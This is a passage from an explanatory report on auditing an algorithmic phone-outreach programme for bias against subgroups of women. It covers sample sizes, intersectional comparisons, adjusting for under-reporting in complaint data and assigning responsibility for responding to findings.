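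Suppose 20% of all women get a call, but only 10% of women in one religious minority do. Interviewers would need to survey about 200 women from the minority and 200 others to detect this difference reliably. If the minority made up 15% of enrolment, a random sample would need roughly 1,300 interviews to include 200 minority women. A telephone survey would leave out the women who are hardest to reach, so some interviews would have to be in person.

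A disadvantage can also be concentrated where two groups overlap. Among candidates aged 46 to 55 in Barcelona, the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men, a ratio just below the 0.80 benchmark. The ratio was 0.94 in the youngest group. Similarly, outreach may serve poor women who share a phone worse than it serves poor women or phone-sharers on average.

But even ten yes-or-no traits produce 180 combinations of two traits, and testing each at the 5% level would give about nine false alarms. Many combinations would also contain too few women for a useful estimate. The Barcelona data had only 285 entries for people recorded as non-binary or other, and Galdón-Clavell treats their very low shortlisting rate as indicative only. A programme could choose a few combinations in advance, based on what health workers know about barriers to using a phone, and pool several months of data for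 each.

Small groups also raise privacy concerns, since a table showing one woman of a certain religion in one neighbourhood could identify her. Published tables should merge small cells. The people responsible for monitoring still need the full figures, under restricted access, because merged cells would hide the groups they are looking for.

### Reports from women and health workers

Women's own reports can reveal problems that no one thought to measure, such as messages in the wrong language, but finding a pattern requires combining the reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) contrasts the US consumer finance complaints system, which concentrates on resolving individual cases, with the US vaccine reporting system, which is meant to find patterns across many reports.

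Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test that checks, as reports of harm arrive, whether any group's share of them is well above its share of the people served. The test allows for overlapping groups and accounts for checking many groups repeatedly. In vaccine and mortgage data, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data behind the original discoveries.

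Estimating harm from reports requires an assumption about how likely each group is to report a problem. For example, we might assume that a group files at most 25% more reports per problem than average. If its share of reports is then 1.75 times its share of the population, its rate of problems is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 divided by 1.25).

Hard-to-reach women are likely to report a smaller share of their problems than average. Suppose they have twice as many problems with message times as other women but are half as likely to report each one. Their share of the reports would then match their share of enrolment, and the test would not detect the problem. *Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) cites research on New York's complaint system which found that some neighbourhoods report the same kind of problem three times as fast as others. The faster ones tend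 to be richer, whiter and better educated. A woman who never gets a live call may also not know that such calls exist, and so have no reason to complain.

Health workers hear about problems that the records leave out. SAHELI's researchers learned a good deal from 24 interviews, two group discussions and about 90 hours of observation over six weeks. To keep collecting this kind of information, the calling app could include a short menu where workers record why a call failed: wrong number, husband answered, poor signal, or asked to call later. But workers who phone only the women the policy selects can't report on anyone else. A few calls a week to randomly chosen women would reach some of the others.

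### Who has to act?

Audits can become a formality if nobody has to respond to them. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers there, which found that only 5% had posted an audit and that 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.80.

Responsibility for monitoring can also easily fall to an organisation that lacks the data to do it. Barcelona's agency had no access to the platform's ranking method, and it did not systematically collect employers' decisions on the candidates it sent. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including hiring systems, to monitor them after launch, with a deadline of December 2027. But much of the necessary data belongs to the organisations that use the systems. Galdón-Clavell argues that those organisations should monitor the systems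 continuously, with help from independent evaluators.

In a phone programme, the organisation that makes the calls has the enrolment, call and listening records, so it is the natural choice to run the weekly checks. Before the results arrive, it should name the person who must respond to each one. The following division of work is a proposal.

| What the monitoring finds | Likely cause | Who acts, and how |
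|---|---|---|
| The filter removes more than 1.25 times as many of a group's members as of all women | Eligibility rule | The programme manager has staff test a random sample of the numbers within a month |
| A group's relative call share is below 0.8 and its engagement is below average | Not yet known | The programme manager starts random calls to the group the next week |
| Random calls help the group significantly more than the model predicted | Bad estimates | The model's developers correct the estimates before the next monthly update |
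| Random calls help about as little as predicted | The objective | The programme's directors decide on a floor, extra weight or another kind of help, and publish their reasons |
| In simulation, another plan reaches a clearly higher total with the same estimates and budget | Failure of the index | The developers replace or adjust the policy |
| Health workers call the group, but few members answer | Timing or phone access | The call supervisor tries other hours or arranges visits |

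Each programme would have to adjust the numerical thresholds to its size and to the number of false alarms its staff can investigate. A threshold should trigger a response only when the difference is too large to be due to chance. An independent reviewer, such as an ethics board with access to the full figures, should check that each response happened, because the managers and developers who must act may be responding to problems with their own decisions.
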